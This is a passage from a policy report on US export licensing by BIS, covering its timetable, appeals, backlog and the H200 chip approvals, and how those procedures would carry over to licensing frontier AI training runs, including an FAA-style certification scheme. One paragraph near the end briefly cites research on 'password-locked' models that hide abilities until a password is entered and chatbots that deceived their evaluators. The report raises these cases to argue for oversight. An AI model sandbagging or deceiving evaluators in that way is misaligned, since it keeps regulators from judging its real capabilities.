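If Energy wants to refuse the license for the machine tool and the other departments would approve it, the case goes to the Operating Committee, a group of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. A department that disagrees with the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, made up of more senior officials, then to a board of department heads, and finally to the President. The time limits for all these steps add up to 90 days.

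| Step | Days allowed | Latest day, if the clock never stops |
|---|---|---|
| First review by BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations from other departments | 30 | 39 |
| Decision by the Operating Committee's chair | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal by a dissenting department | 5 | 58 |
| Vote of the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 |
| Further appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Vote of the Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 |
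| Appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

About 1% of applications traditionally reached the Operating Committee, and departments appealed 5% to 10% of its decisions, Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the committee from 2015 to 2021, wrote in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*. At those rates, about 100 of every 10,000 applications would go to the Operating Committee, and 5 to 10 would go on appeal to the Advisory Committee.

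The chair of the Operating Committee, a career civil servant at Commerce, hears the departments and usually decides alone. The committee decides by majority vote only in a few categories, including commercial communications satellites and certain jet engine technology. A Department of Commerce order bars the chair from also serving as the department's representative on the committee. The Advisory Committee, made up of political officials, always votes, and a tie leaves the chair's decision in place.

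Critics in Congress think this gives Commerce too much power. A House committee report called for majority voting in the Operating Committee, especially on exports to China, and cited a 60% increase in decisions without consensus over fiscal years 2017 to 2019, according to the law-firm summary *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*. Kim, who had made the chair's recent decisions, maintained that the vast majority of them followed unanimous recommendations, and that the chair overruled Defense only when Defense's recommendation lacked factual support or did not meet the regulatory standard for denial. Both accounts can be true, since a small number that grows by 60% is still small.

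### What stops the clock, and what happens after 90 days

The 90 days are calendar days, but several kinds of delay don't count:

- time the applicant takes to supply information, or delay to which it agrees
- checks on a foreign buyer before the decision, if officials request them and report on them promptly
- requests for assurances from a foreign government, and consultations that international arrangements require
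- advance notice to Congress, which takes 30 days for certain exports to countries that the United States designates as supporters of terrorism

If the manufacturer takes 25 days to answer a question from the Department of Energy and a visit to the buyer takes another 40, BIS leaves those 65 days out of its count. A license issued on day 85 of that count would come 150 days after registration.

BIS is supposed to resolve an application or refer it to the President by day 90, but nothing in Part 750 turns a delay into an approval, so a late application stays pending. The executive order also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. The exporter can ask about its application and complain to Congress, but cannot use the order to force a decision.

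As it appears in the U.S. Code, a 2018 law contains only a "sense of Congress" that export controls should follow the executive order's procedures, and another that BIS should generally decide applications within 30 days. BIS nevertheless calls the 90 days a "statutory benchmark", and *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of exporters by the think tank CSIS, says the law codified the order.

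The *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*, introduced in the House of Representatives in April, would write a 90-day goal into the law and count the days from submission rather than registration. After 120 days BIS would have to tell the applicant why it had not decided. Even this bill would not grant a license by default. Representative Gregory Meeks, one of the sponsors, offered the same text in June as an amendment to a larger bill.

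The written timetable also omits a step that some exporters now describe. Several unnamed people cited in the Transport Topics article said that since 2025 the under secretary who runs BIS has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. Another person familiar with the bureau acknowledged tighter control but denied that it had caused a backlog. Some of the 31 companies that answered the CSIS survey in early 2026 likewise believed that applications, mainly for China, were waiting at final approval for guidance from BIS leaders. The sample was small, and companies with complaints were more likely to answer. The regulation sets no separate time limit for such a review. In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), only 30% of respondents believed that BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent.

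### Four possible outcomes

BIS approves most applications, and in fiscal 2023 it approved 85% of those it processed. The license for the machine tool covers only the item, use and parties in the application, up to a stated quantity and value. It usually lasts four years, but BIS can suspend or revoke it without notice.

Approval often comes with conditions, such as a duty to report on how the buyer uses the tool. The departments put considerable effort into drafting these conditions and may agree to an export only because of them. Defense officials told GAO about seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed to. BIS replied that it had removed conditions from five of the seven because the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the transaction. Defense learned of the removals only when its staff looked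 up the old licenses as precedents for new applications.

If BIS intends to deny the application, it must send the manufacturer a letter within five days of that decision. The letter gives the legal basis, the reasons as far as secrecy allows, and any changes that would lead BIS to reconsider. The manufacturer has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final 45 days after the letter, and the manufacturer then has another 45 days to appeal.

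BIS can also return an application without action, either because the export needs no license or because the application has a crucial defect that BIS could not correct. This is not a refusal, but if the manufacturer resubmits, BIS treats it as a new application and restarts the processing clock. A sale can therefore be delayed for longer than the processing time of either application.

### Checks before and after shipment

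Officials usually judge the buyer from documents and intelligence. BIS sometimes does a pre-license check to find out whether the buyer exists, is reliable and has described its plans truthfully. If the foreign government prevents the check, BIS considers that when deciding on the application. After shipment, officials can verify that the tool is where it should be and that the buyer is using it as promised.

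BIS completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Only 54 took place before a license decision, or fewer than one for every 500 applications. The rest were post-shipment verifications. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks. In a review of firearms exports, GAO warned that monitoring could be inconsistent around the world without staff dedicated to these checks.

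### Which steps would carry over to a training license

An export officer asks what the item is, who will receive it and how they will use it, and can compare the answers with published control lists. The administrative steps around those questions would suit a training license well, but the questions fit less well, partly because the developer may not yet have any customer for the model.

| Step | Export license | Training license |
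|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to apply | Exporter checks the control list, destination, buyer and use | Developer compares its planned computation with a threshold |
| Registration and completeness check | BIS registers the application and asks for missing documents | Carries over |
| Identifying the item | Officer checks the classification of a product that usually exists | No close counterpart, since nobody can test the model yet |
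| Vetting the recipient | Officials assess the foreign buyer | Changes to vetting the developer, its computing suppliers and anyone with access to the weights |
| Judging the use | Officials assess a stated use | Carries over poorly, since a general-purpose model has many uses |
| Referral and appeals | Other departments have 30 days, followed by a dispute procedure | Carries over |
| Decision | Approval, conditions, denial or return | Carries over |
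| Check before the decision | Officials visit the buyer | Changes to inspecting the data center and its security |
| Check afterwards | Officials verify the item's location and use | Changes to monitoring the run and testing the model |

The rules on amending an export license would also be useful for licensing training runs. BIS lists minor changes that an exporter can make without asking, such as lowering the price or updating a buyer's address within the same country. It also generally lets the total value of shipments, but not the quantity, exceed the licensed amount by up to 10%. A training license could similarly let a developer with a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP use up to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP before it had to apply again.

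The low rate of disputes over export licenses would probably not carry over to training runs. According to Kim, most cases that reach the Operating Committee involve new issues, unclear rules or inconsistent precedents. When BIS imposed license requirements on exports to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 without clearly defining what officials should approve, the committee's caseload grew sharply. Every early training application would raise new issues. The number of disputes would still be manageable, even if every training application went to the committee. At the traditional rate of 1%, BIS's roughly 30,500 applications in 2025 would have produced about 305 committee cases. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies only 88 American training applications in 2027, even under the broadest counting rule, although each would probably take the committee longer.

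Deadlines for training-run licenses would need more care. Most of the foreign delays that pause the deadline for an export license would disappear, since a domestic training run involves no foreign buyer to visit and usually no other government to consult. Requests for information would remain, and under the executive order departments can make further requests after receiving the first answers. Reviewers would also have many more questions, because they would have no control list for classifying a model. If each question paused the deadline, a developer could wait half a year for a decision that the office counted as meeting a 90-day limit.

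## How many export licenses are handled, how long they take, and why the wait has grown

BIS decides more than a hundred export license applications on an ordinary working day and approves most of them. But the average application took 62 days in fiscal 2025, up from 38 in fiscal 2023, even though the bureau processed about a fifth fewer applications. The figures below come from BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal years 2023 and 2025.

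| Period | Applications processed | Average processing time | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023) | 37,943 | 38 days | 85% |
| Calendar 2024 | Not reported | 60 days | Not reported |
| Calendar 2025 | About 30,500 | 62 days | Not reported |

The table mixes a fiscal year with two calendar years, so the last three months of 2023 are missing. The 38-day average includes the time the Departments of Defense, Energy and State spent on their reviews. BIS had not released its annual report for 2024 by July 2026, when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for it in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg (reprinted in Transport Topics) that the number of licenses processed fell by roughly 25% in 2025, which would put the 2024 total at about 40,700.

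Applications took about 40 days on average in fiscal 2022, Shepardson reported for Reuters, so fiscal 2023 was not unusually fast. The caseload had grown by 53% in the decade to fiscal 2023, from the 24,782 applications that GAO found BIS had processed in fiscal 2013.

Of the 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023, BIS approved 32,365, returned 4,998 without action and denied 580, or about 2%. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices Part 1* points out that applying is slow and expensive, and that companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal, so the low denial rate doesn't necessarily mean BIS is lenient. AI developers would probably behave the same way, which would make the approval rate for training licenses a poor measure of how strict the licensing office was.

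BIS was much slower at telling companies how the rules classified their products. It closed 3,700 classification requests in fiscal 2023 and took an average of 201 days on each, although the regulation allows 14. A developer unsure whether its planned training run needed a license would be asking a similar question.

### The State Department and the United Kingdom

BIS's totals leave out most weapons, whose exporters apply to the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls under separate regulations. The government has moved many less sensitive items from State's list to BIS's. In fiscal 2023, BIS processed 12,328 applications for military items of this kind, such as aircraft parts, along with 6,107 for firearms and 670 for spacecraft. Together these made up about half of its caseload. BIS approved 92% of the applications for military items, many of which were probably for routine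 sales of products its officers already knew.

Britain's Export Control Joint Unit licenses both military and dual-use goods. It made 10,921 decisions on standard individual licenses in 2025, 4% fewer than in 2024, according to its *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). It issued a license in 95% of those decisions. The unit reports the share of applications it finishes within 20 and 60 working days (about 4 and 12 weeks). It is moving to a new computer system that measures time differently from the old one, so it publishes separate results for each.

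| Standard individual licenses | Closed within 20 working days | Closed within 60 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 70% | 99% |
| Old system, 2024 | 60% | 84% |
| Old system, 2025 | 51% | 72% |
| New system, 2024 | 47% | 93% |
| New system, 2025 | 53% | 91% |

The unit missed both targets in both years. The median wait in early 2026 was 16 days in the new system and 18 in the old one, yet 22% of applications in the old system took more than 60 working days. Britain also issues open licenses, which let one exporter make many shipments and take longer to approve. In 2025 the unit closed only 55% of the open license applications in the old system within 60 working days.

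### How many applications are waiting

BIS does not regularly publish the size of its backlog, but Little's law gives an estimate. This is a result from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines:

L = λ × W

L is the average number of applications pending, λ the average number that arrive each day, and W the average number of days each one spends in the system. If 10 applications arrive a day and each takes 30 days, about 300 are pending at any moment. The law holds whatever order officials process them in, and even if some take a week and others a year, but the backlog must be roughly stable over the period.

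With the number of processed applications standing in for arrivals, the results for BIS are:

- Fiscal 2023: 37,943 ÷ 365 × 38 ≈ 4,000 pending
- Calendar 2025: 30,500 ÷ 365 × 62 ≈ 5,200 pending

BIS therefore had almost a third more applications pending in 2025, even though it was processing fewer. The increase may have been larger. Another person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that applications fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025, less than the 25% fall in processed licenses. If BIS kept up with new applications in 2024, those percentages mean that it received about 4,100 more applications in 2025 than it processed. This estimate is rough at best, because both percentages come from anonymous people, one of whom was defending the bureau. Warren asked BIS how many applications it had received and processed, which would show how much the backlog grew.

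By the same formula, an office that received 88 AI training applications a year (one of the earlier estimates for 2027) would have about 15 pending if each took 62 days and about 43 if each took 180 days.

### Why averages hide the slowest cases

If an office decides 90 easy applications in 20 days each and 10 hard ones in 220 days each, its average is 40 days, although no applicant waits close to 40 days. If the hard cases then take 440 days each, the average rises to 62 days, even though 90 of the 100 applicants wait no longer than before.

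These numbers are invented, but BIS's record partly follows the same pattern. Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, testified that applications involving China took an average of 77 days in fiscal 2022, against about 40 for all applications (quoted in Shepardson). The government approved 69.9% of them.

The 62-day average also leaves out unfinished applications, so it would not include one filed in January 2025 and still pending at the end of the year. Returned applications do count as finished.

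Slow cases make up a much larger share of the backlog than of the year's applications. Suppose 5% of BIS's applications in 2025 took 300 days. By Little's law, about 1,250 of them would be pending at any time, or roughly a quarter of the 5,200 pending applications. Exporters with difficult applications can therefore describe a bureau in crisis even though the two-month average BIS reports is accurate.

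### What exporters report

The CSIS survey ran from January to March 2026. CSIS distributed it through three trade associations for the semiconductor and information technology industries, and asked for one response per company from the person in charge of trade compliance. It received 41 responses, of which 31 had substantive answers. About two-thirds of those companies were in the semiconductor industry, and 94% had more than 500 employees.

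Of the companies that answered the question on timing, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and 33% reported averages between 300 and 390 days. Only 22% reported an average within the 90-day limit. These percentages are consistent with 27 answers, so the 56% probably represents 15 companies. Companies that mainly exported to China reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the other companies, of which there were only seven.

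The survey probably attracted dissatisfied companies, and nobody could verify their answers. The trade associations' members also have an interest in faster licensing. Each company counted once, however many applications it had filed, so the results can't be compared directly with BIS's average across all applications. They are better evidence that long waits are common among large chip companies than that the typical application takes six months.

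Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* describes a flash survey of 31 respondents that the US-China Business Council carried out in July 2026. Two-thirds had license applications pending for at least three months, and 31% had applications pending for one to two years. 56% said that comparable applications used to take one to three months. The council represents companies that do business with China, so its respondents were likely to have the applications that BIS finds hardest. A company with one stuck application among fifty would also count toward the 31%. Still, an application pending for over a year is well outside the timetable, even allowing for some pauses in the clock.

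Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days for licenses to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom in the first half of 2025, according to data the association collected. That was twice BIS's overall average for fiscal 2023, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates the slowdown. Chip sales to allies need a license only in special circumstances, so these were not typical cases, and the period included a pause in licensing in early 2025.

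### Twenty-one applications for AI chips

The H200 is an Nvidia chip for training and running AI models. Until January 2026, BIS generally refused to license chips of this class for China, a policy known as a presumption of denial. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and that BIS switched to case-by-case review the following month. The government would take 25% of the revenue from these sales.

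In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records for Nvidia's H200 and a similar AMD chip. According to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), the two companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December and May. By May 11, BIS had approved 879,868 of them in 21 applications. At its 2025 pace, BIS decides 21 applications in less than two working hours, but these 21 concerned how much computing power Chinese AI companies would have. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Tencent, Baidu and BYD received everything they asked for, while Alibaba received 75,000 of about 950,000.

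Nvidia said that review and licensing took more than half a year, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. This probably describes the whole process rather than each application, since BIS had approved 21 applications within about five months of Trump's announcement. Officials spent much of the time deciding the policy, because they first had to write the export terms, and applications piled up in the meantime. Once the president wanted the sales, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

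An American license did not guarantee delivery. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The Chinese government required its own import licenses, and the first deliveries under them came in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia booked $2.4 billion in revenue from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, and has since stopped shipping the chips there.

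The long review did not ensure careful vetting either. New York Times reporters found an empty building at the address given by one approved buyer, New Matrix, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. The chairman of the House committee called New Matrix a fake company.

Nvidia had already faced a similar problem with the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export* cited an August 2025 Reuters report in which officials called the licensing backlog the worst in more than 30 years.

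Training applications would be much more like these 21 than the other 30,000, because they would be few, each would involve a large investment, and senior officials would want a say in many of them.

### Why the wait has grown

The average wait rose from 38 to 60 days before the second Trump administration took office, and by only two more days in 2025. Most public explanations of the slowdown begin with that administration, so they cannot account for the first 22 days of the increase.

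BIS told Congress that it had processed licenses "expeditiously" despite a 43-day government shutdown, taking about as long as in 2024 and staying well within the 90-day benchmark. It also presented its stricter approach as an achievement. The Biden administration had granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, BIS's main blacklist, while BIS granted only 16 new ones between April and December 2025.

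The comparison with 2024 is fair, but the comparison with the 90-day benchmark is much weaker. The 90-day limit applies to each application, so thousands of decisions could have been late even with an average of 62 days. Even in fiscal 2023, BIS missed Congress's nonbinding 30-day goal.

#### Harder cases and a stretched staff

The wait may have grown before 2025 because applications became harder to review. The government tightened controls on chips for China in October 2022 and widened controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. In January 2024 a BIS official admitted to delays in chip licensing and said most had been resolved, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving ‘Many’ Huawei Applications, Official Says* (2024). Disputes between departments may also have become more common. The Operating Committee, which settles them, reviewed 614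 cases in fiscal 2023, or 1.6% of the total, compared with a traditional rate of about 1%.

A larger share of China cases could not alone have raised the average to 60 days. If those cases still took 77 days and all others took no more than 40, China would have had to account for more than half of all applications. China cases, other cases, or both must have become slower.

Delays in Britain offer some support for this explanation, because they occurred without the American shutdown or change of leadership. The Export Control Joint Unit blamed them on more complex casework, especially for dual-use goods, and on expanding sanctions. But it also blamed the change of computer system, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the cases caused.

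BIS's workload had also grown while its staffing had not. GAO found that Export Administration, the division that handles licensing, had 217 posts in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024. Applications per post rose from about 114 to 174 over the decade to 2023. In Nextgov's *Export control agency lacks funding and tech to manage its workload* (2024), Estevez complained that the budget for core export control work had been flat since 2010 after inflation. BIS therefore had little spare capacity for a busy year, which 2024 seems to have been.

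BIS may have more work because of new controls it issued on November 16, 2026, on advanced chips and on remote access to computing power in some foreign data centers. The law firm Wiley describes the controls in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

#### The loss of staff

BIS lost 101 employees, or 19% of its workforce, between 2024 and spring 2026. Bloomberg's review of LinkedIn profiles and other records found that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licensing. Ten of the division's 12 most senior posts had changed hands.

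The drop in output closely matches the loss of staff. With a fifth of the 218 employees gone and nobody replaced, the 30,500 applications handled in 2025 come to about 175 per person, almost exactly the 2023 figure. The match is partly a coincidence, because some of those employees left after 2025 and others were never licensing officers. The number of applications submitted also fell by 15%, so the work for each remaining employee would have increased by only about 6%.

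The loss of experienced staff may have done more damage than the drop in headcount. A new officer can approve a familiar aircraft part, but an unusual application to export chips needs someone who knows the technology and the precedents. Respondents to the CSIS survey complained that BIS had too little semiconductor expertise and took a long time to assign an officer. BIS has received more money for 2026, but most of it is for enforcement rather than licensing.

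#### The shutdown

The 43-day shutdown fell in the last quarter of 2025, so at most 49 days of the year remained after it. If BIS made decisions at an even pace whenever it was open, about 15% of the year's decisions came in those final weeks. Even if the shutdown delayed each of them by the full 43 days, it added only about 6.5 days to the annual average.

Without the 2025 shutdown, that year's average might have been around 56 days, slightly better than in 2024, so BIS's argument has some merit. A complete stop would also have removed 12% of the year's working time, which could explain more than half of the fall in output since 2023. Some delay carried over into 2026, as it did after the 35-day shutdown that ended in January 2019. FreightWaves' *Patience tried by export license backlog* reports that new applications then queued behind a heavy backlog. But the 2025 shutdown came too late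 to explain the 76-day waits early that year, and it was too short to explain applications pending for over a year.

#### Personal review by the under secretary

One current and two former BIS employees told NPR that Kessler personally screens every application because he fears a wrong decision, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026). The current employee saw no pattern in what Kessler was looking for. Bloomberg's sources had disagreed over whether his closer control caused the backlog.

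Kessler's review could plausibly be a bottleneck. BIS handled about 122 applications per working day in 2025, and spending two minutes on each would take him four hours a day, on top of running the bureau. He has a computer system to speed up the checks, and he presumably passes most routine cases quickly, since the average wait barely changed in his first year. His review is a better explanation for a small number of very long waits, which have little effect on the average, and none while the applications are still pending.

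#### Deliberate policy

The clearest example of a deliberate delay came at the start of the administration, when BIS began pausing many license reviews around February 5, 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). An industry official with more than twenty years' experience said they had never seen the bureau stop like that. Bloomberg found the pause still in effect in March. At a staff meeting a year later, some employees groaned when Kessler denied that there was any pause.

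Later delays seem to reflect indecision more than a plan. Kate Koren, who left BIS in January and co-wrote the CSIS report, told NPR that the Trump administration had not decided whether to restrict technology for security reasons or promote American sales. She traced the confusion to Trump's October 2025 meeting with President Xi Jinping, after which the administration suddenly rolled back stricter controls. In January 2024, under President Biden, most applications involving Huawei were also stuck in interagency review while officials reconsidered the policy.

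The best explanation for the longest waits is that applications are held for a political decision after licensing officers have finished their work. This fits the longer times for China in the CSIS survey, the reports of applications held at final approval, and the H200 applications, which moved once the president had decided. Hiring more licensing officers would do little for applications at that stage.

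## What officials would have to examine in a training run

An official deciding on a training run could examine only the developer's plan, its record with earlier models and its data centers, whereas an export officer can look up a machine tool in a control list. Salvador, then an undergraduate at Harvard, worked out the most detailed design for such a review in *Certified Safe* (2024). He borrowed most of it from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft in the United States.

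### From the compute threshold to the certificate

The scheme would put a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy. A developer would first have to tell the agency how much computation it plans to use for pre-training and fine-tuning combined. If the total exceeds 10^26 FLOP, the project would need certification. The agency could also require certification for a slightly smaller project or one with an unusual design.

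If the threshold is public, developers can tell whether they need a license even if officials keep their tests secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have worked this way for decades. The government publishes limits on things like encryption strength but classifies its methods of assessment. The Trump administration has no published threshold for its reviews of finished models. As of mid-October 2026 it had not released the framework for those reviews, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models the framework covers among the things still unclear.

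For most projects above the threshold, the agency would appoint a board of officials, inspectors and independent machine-learning experts. The board would decide how closely to supervise the project, depending on the developer's experience, the novelty of the design and the planned release date. It would then judge the developer's Training Authorization Application. If the board was satisfied, the agency would issue a Training Authorization, in effect a training license, listing the approved design, timetable, computation, data centers and precautions.

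During the months of training, one team at the agency would monitor the run while another drew up a Certification Basis, the list of requirements that the finished model must meet before release. The developer would meanwhile plan tests for each requirement. Salvador would save time mainly by having the two teams work at once.

He wants the requirements to be as specific as the FAA's. For example, once a two-engine airliner is 400 feet above the runway, it must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, and it set 32 for the Airbus A380. An AI agency could likewise add conditions partway through a run. If tests suggested that a model would be able to browse the internet by itself, the agency might require the model to obey the instructions that websites publish for automated visitors.

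After training, the developer would run the planned tests and explain how the results met each requirement. Officials would have full access to the model and would repeat a sample of the tests, preferably without announcing which ones. If the model fell short, the developer could supply more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask to release it in a more limited way. The final certificate would state where and how the developer may deploy the model, and the agency could later suspend or revoke the certificate.

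The scheme therefore contains two licenses, and Salvador does not think a government has to introduce them together. The government could first require approval before release, then also require approval before training when models become more tempting to steal.

### What a developer would file before training

Salvador's proposed application has five parts: the model's design and data, a training timetable, predicted capabilities at checkpoints, safety measures, and the security of each site. He treats stopping points as a consequence of the predictions, but an application should state them explicitly because officials can judge them before the run. The table adapts his list.

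| What the developer files | What an official could verify before deciding | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Planned computation: FLOP for each stage, chips, dates and sites | Whether the chips, dates and model size fit the stated total | Whether the developer will want to extend the run |
| Expected capabilities: test scores at set checkpoints, with ranges | The trial runs behind the forecast, and how accurate the developer's past forecasts were | Abilities that did not appear in any trial |
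| Security of the weights: sites, access lists and defenses | The defenses themselves, through inspections and simulated attacks | Whether an insider or a stronger attacker could still get in |
| Safety measures: tests during training, isolation of the model, staff responsible | Whether the measures are in place and the staff know what to do | Whether they would work on a more capable model than expected |
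| Stopping points: results that halt training, and who can restart it | Whether each one is precise enough to apply, and whether someone has authority to enforce it | Whether the tests would detect the ability in time |

An official can check the planned computation in two independent ways. The first uses the model, and the second uses the hardware:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C ≈ n × s × t

Officials can estimate a run's computation, C, in FLOP with two formulas. The first is C = 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens of training data. The second is C = nst, where n is the number of chips, s is the FLOP each one sustains per second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. By the second, 50,000 H100 chips, each sustaining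 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, would take about 57 days. If the developer has reserved the chips for 120 days, the official should ask how it plans to use the other 63.

Security is also fairly easy to inspect, because the data center usually exists before the run. Salvador suggests certifying sites in advance up to a "security level", defined by which attackers they can keep out. A site that can stop ordinary criminals might not stop a foreign intelligence service. But the level a run needs depends on how valuable or dangerous the model will be, so officials would need some forecast of its capabilities even to decide on security.

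### Predicting a model that does not exist yet

Developers can forecast a model's loss, which is a measure of its average error in predicting the next fragment of text. Loss falls along a smooth curve as computation grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. A simple version is:

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

L is the loss, C is the computation, and E is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used. The developer estimates E, a and b from small trial runs, then extends the curve to the size of the planned run. If b is 0.05, for example, using ten times as much computation removes about 11% of the loss above E.

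An official can learn little about a model's danger from its loss. The official needs to know whether the model could help someone break into a power grid or make a pathogen. Salvador describes methods for predicting test scores from forecast loss, but he notes that these methods may not reveal abilities that appear suddenly in larger models.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But the same report described a reasoning test on which models had done worse as they grew larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computation. A developer extrapolating from much smaller training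 runs could miss an ability like that.

A forecast based on pre-training can also be wrong about the final model, because it does not account for how much the model will gain from post-training. Some improvements require no training at all. For example, researchers found that existing models solved problems better when prompted to write out their reasoning step by step.

Computation alone is an even rougher guide, since the largest run need not produce the best model. A developer's own trial runs are better evidence, so a licensing office would need access to them. Much of the published work on scaling laws also predates the recent growth in the use of reinforcement learning.

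Officials could still use forecasts to decide how much protection a run needs, which is mainly what Salvador proposes. The developer would forecast a range of results for each checkpoint, and its precautions would have to cover capabilities somewhat above that range. A developer that forecast too high would pay for unnecessary protection, while one that forecast too low might have to pause. Salvador thinks this would encourage accurate forecasts.

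That incentive may be weak for a company racing its competitors. The company has to pay for protection before the run starts but may never have to pause, so it has a reason to forecast low. It could also submit very wide ranges. Salvador would accept wide ranges for especially novel models, but if a range covers every plausible score, no result can count as unexpected.

### Testing a half-trained model

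During training, officials can compare the forecast with tests of the model's checkpoints. Developers routinely save checkpoints. The Pythia project, for instance, released 16 language models with 154 checkpoints each.

Testing a half-trained model well takes more work because it often follows instructions badly, so it may fail a test even though it has the relevant knowledge. Developers can reduce this problem by fine-tuning a copy before they test it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the first version of OpenAI's safety policy, describes a plan to do this at least every time "effective" training computation doubles. Effective computation also accounts for better algorithms.

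If a developer trains at a constant speed, tests at each doubling of computation become further apart. In a 200-day run, the last four tests would be on days 25, 50, 100 and 200, with none between day 100 and the end. Reinforcement learning could make the gap longer. If a developer added 3 × 10^25 FLOP of it to a base model trained with 10^26, the raw total would rise by only 30%, far short of another doubling. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* also warns that a model's risks could change within a threefold increase in computation or less. A license should therefore schedule tests by date and training stage as well as by computation.

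Salvador suggests running small tests very often, larger ones less often and the full set at regular intervals. A sudden improvement on a small test would prompt a closer look.

Success on a test shows that a model has an ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it. Salvador cites research on "password-locked" models, which perform like weaker models until someone enters a password, and experiments in which chatbots deceived their evaluators. Officials who see only a developer's reported scores would have trouble detecting either problem, which is one reason he wants them to have access to the model itself.

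### The scheme's unsolved problems

Salvador grades twelve difficulties by how seriously they threaten the scheme. He calls five of them "deep", meaning that the scheme will not succeed without significant further work on them. Two of the five are writing a complete list of requirements and showing that a model meets them.

The FAA can write specific requirements because it has decades of experience with aircraft. For example, it requires that a flight attendant be able to enter the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated, a rule that depended on someone anticipating that emergency. Officials overseeing AI could overlook an important danger or assume that future accidents will resemble past ones. Safeguards that each work alone could also fail together. Requirements tied to particular tests would need frequent replacement, since models often master a new test within a few years.

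Even with a good list, an agency would struggle to say how much risk is acceptable. For commercial space launches, the FAA limits the expected number of casualties to 0.0001. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for most of the dangers from a frontier model.

Salvador mentions a proposal to give each safety claim a probability and then combine them. Suppose an application depends on 20 independent claims, and officials are 99.7% confident in each. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.997^20, or about 94%, which leaves about a 6% chance that at least one is false. The 99.7% figure would itself be largely a matter of judgment. Salvador thinks an agency might manage without exact probabilities, for instance by requiring developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

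These problems affect the release certificate most, because it is supposed to establish that a model is safe to use. A training license could have fewer requirements, but officials would also have less evidence.

Salvador is less worried about resources. Only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, but he expects outside consultants and automated tests to reduce the number of experts an agency needs. He also assumes that developers will start no more than a few projects a year. That estimate looks too low compared with Kumar and Manning's median forecast, which implies at least 18 American applications in 2027.

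He does call the falling cost of training a deep resource problem. In 2024, training a model with the capabilities then associated with 10^26 FLOP cost more than $150 million. He cites a forecast that this cost will fall to $1 million by 2028 and below $100,000 before 2030. Such a rapid fall would make it even harder to decide whether to raise or lower a fixed threshold.

### The comparison with drugs

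In May 2026 the White House was reportedly considering government approval for new AI models, and some officials compared it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval process for medicines. Two think-tank writers objected to the comparison for different reasons.

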